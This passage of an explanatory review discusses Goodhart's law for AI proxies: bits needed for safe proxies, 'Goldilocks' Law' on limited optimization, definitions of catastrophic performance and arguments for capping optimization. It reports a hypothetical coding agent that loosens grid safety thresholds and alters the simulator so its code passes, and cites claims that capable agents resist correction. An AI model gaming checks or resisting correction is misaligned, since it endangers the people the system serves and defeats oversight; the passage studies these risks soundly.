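The left side is the mutual information between M and G. A designer who describes people's preferences in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits.

With V† = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL factor is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. If the cap is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

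The KL factor grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p accounts for the designer needing alternatives, since that outcome may turn out to be impossible. If each safe outcome is attainable with probability p, the designer would have to try 1/p of them on average to find an attainable one.

The proof is easiest when each outcome is independently safe (G = 1) with probability s and otherwise worth 0. Suppose each outcome is attainable with probability p = 1/L. We can model this by giving every outcome a random label from 1 to L, drawing one label at random, and making only the outcomes with that label attainable.

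The optimizer picks the highest-scoring outcome with the drawn label. The designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, so the proxy has to identify a good outcome for each of the L labels. A choice made without information is safe with probability s, and raising that probability to v takes at least d(v‖s) bits. Outcomes with different labels have independent goal values, so the bits required for each label add up. Since d is convex, the total is at least L·d(V‖s), where V is the average of v over the labels and therefore the optimizer's average goal value.

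### When is that too much information?

The 2.3 million bits would fit in 290 kilobytes and 2.3 billion bits in 290 megabytes, which is little to store but slow to collect from people's comparisons. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so even the smaller requirement takes at least 2.3 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 comparisons in their experiments. With an attainability of one in a million, 300,000 bits would allow an average goal value of at most 0.125.

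Language models also learn from trillions of tokens of text. Ten terabytes of text would meet the bound down to an attainability of about one in 34 trillion, if every bit were information about G. But much of that text has little to do with what people want. Meeting the bound doesn't make a proxy safe either, because the bound is only a minimum.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and whose proxy is based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could patch this loophole, but there are too many others to list.

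An outcome here is the entire future sequence of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the KL factor counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. With a threshold of 0.5, the factor reaches one terabyte only if u is about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. It might be that small if outcomes are arbitrary strings of data, almost none of which describe a working grid, but the paper doesn't show that it is.

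The requirement also depends heavily on the threshold. With u = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, an average goal value of 0.02 requires only about 5,600 bits. The theorem is therefore much weaker evidence against small improvements on the uninformed level than against good performance.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the goal values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell share one goal value, which is independent of the other cells' values. The same bound then holds, with the attainability of cells replacing the attainability of outcomes.

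They argue that this barely helps. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome. But suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. There is then a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and if no cell has a higher chance, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. There are many ways to keep a grid running safely, and an obstacle to one may not block the others. So the case for an enormous requirement depends on whether similar outcomes become impossible together.

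Another assumption is that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful because humans evolved to need the oxygen that Earth has and have spent thousands of years changing the world to suit themselves. The designer's knowledge can also raise p, because an engineer who already knows what the grid can and can't do has fewer possibilities to plan for.

The theorem also needs a particular rule for breaking ties. A proxy that gives every outcome the same score contains no information about G. If the optimizer then chose a fixed policy, such as doing nothing, it could achieve the contemporary value, and the theorem would be false. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by breaking ties according to a fixed list of outcome distributions, not of policies. In practice, a developer could build a system that does nothing unless its objective gives it a clear reason to act.

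The assumption that the proxy is fixed is perhaps the most restrictive. If the optimizer can learn what is attainable before asking people what they want, people don't need to plan for every possibility. In the simple case with s = 0.01, it could ask about attainable outcomes one at a time and would find a safe one after 100 questions on average. This works only if people can judge an outcome from a description and the optimizer waits for their answer. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on online learning, in which the optimizer asks questions, receives feedback on its behavior and infers preferences from its surroundings. They don't determine when this would prevent a catastrophe.

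They also leave open whether the result applies to models that developers stop training early and deploy with fixed parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly maximize anything, although it might behave as if it did.

### Goldilocks' Law

A weaker optimizer can do better than both random behavior and full maximization. One such optimizer chooses each policy that achieves the contemporary value with probability proportional to e^(βM), where M is the policy's average proxy score and β measures optimization pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive β for which the average goal value exceeds the contemporary value. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies achieving the contemporary value differ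 in their true value.

The proof uses a proxy *M* = *aG* + noise, where *a* is a small positive number and the noise is Gaussian and independent of *G*. Shrinking *a* can reduce the proxy's information about *G* to any level above zero. As β first rises from zero, the noise cancels out on average, and the mean goal value rises at a rate equal to *a* times the average variance of *G* among the starting policies.

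In the example with 100 policies, suppose the proxy is G plus standard Gaussian noise for each outcome. At β = 0.5, the average goal value is about 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 from choosing at random. Fully maximizing the proxy reduces it to about 0.32.

The law doesn't cover every imprecise proxy. If M = −G, even the weakest optimization does harm. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right β or guarantee a large gain, so the proof doesn't fully support the paper's claim that suitable limits yield "valuable outcomes". Finding the best β would require measuring the goal, as Gao and colleagues did to locate the peaks they observed.

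### What counts as a catastrophe

Comparing an AI system with the best possible one doesn't distinguish harm from missed opportunities. The worst possible system is also a poor reference point, because it would have to be deliberately malicious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points.

The baseline value is the average goal value if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is the average for a sequence of states unrelated to people's preferences. To make this precise, they use the distribution with the shortest computer program among those independent of G. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

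V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

If the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, η is the share of the difference the system has destroyed. A robot that knocks over a vase destroys a tiny share. In one of the paper's examples, people gradually move toward a good location on a 48-by-48 grid. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

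Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would naturally call a loss on this grid a catastrophe, so they give a more intuitive example from the computer game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells. Filling every cell with a random block would destroy the city but almost certainly wouldn't produce the one the player hates most, where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case.

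They had previously used the value a fully competent agent would achieve by optimizing a goal unrelated to human preferences, which is essentially the primordial value. They now call that definition "problematic" because it depends on what such an agent would do to the world. That objection doesn't undermine the theorem about information. Under the theorem's assumptions, the primordial and orthogonal values are equal, since both are the average goal value of an outcome chosen without regard to preferences. Outside those assumptions, the two values can differ.

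### The case for a principled limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They start from the premise that the objective developers write down or learn from data is never exactly what the developers want, and that the trained model doesn't fully satisfy even that objective. It falls short because it can't represent every possible function, its data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the optimum.

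Maier and colleagues then cite work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error. Nobody can observe these tails for human preferences, and the error can grow in any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default", and that nobody can locate in advance the point where harm begins. They also expect capable agents to preserve themselves and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any goal. This tendency, known as instrumental convergence, could make the damage irreversible. They propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

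Not knowing how heavy the error's tail is gives only weak reason to expect harm by default, because even a very heavy tail can't push the average goal value below its starting point unless the error depends on the goal. Reward models probably do have errors that depend on the goal, so the conclusion could still be right. The claim that instrumental convergence is inevitable is also disputed. Maier and colleagues cite David Thorstad, and Southan, Ward and Semler, as critics.

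Nobody can tell whether the proposed safety margin is large enough without knowing where harm begins. A cap on the density ratio avoids this problem because its bound on harm holds wherever that point is.

Cross and colleagues also favor limited optimizers such as quantilizers, which impose this kind of cap. They consider a finite set of states, with goal and proxy values between 0 and 1. If no state has a goal value of 1, a single wrong proxy value can make full optimization choose the worst state. If some states do, the proxy must also undervalue all of them for full optimization to choose the worst state.

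Their example is a railway junction with two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, turning only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both causes a crash, worth 0. If a proxy values the first three outcomes correctly but gives the crash a value of 1, the optimizer will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are over a million configurations, so a proxy could be right about 99.9999% of them and still rate a crash highest.

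Like their result on wrong weights, this one proves only that bad proxies exist. Suppose one of the four junction states, chosen at random, gets a random proxy value between 0 and 1. The optimizer then chooses the crash only if the crash state is the one picked and its value exceeds 0.9. The probability of that is 2.5%, which may still be too high for a railway.
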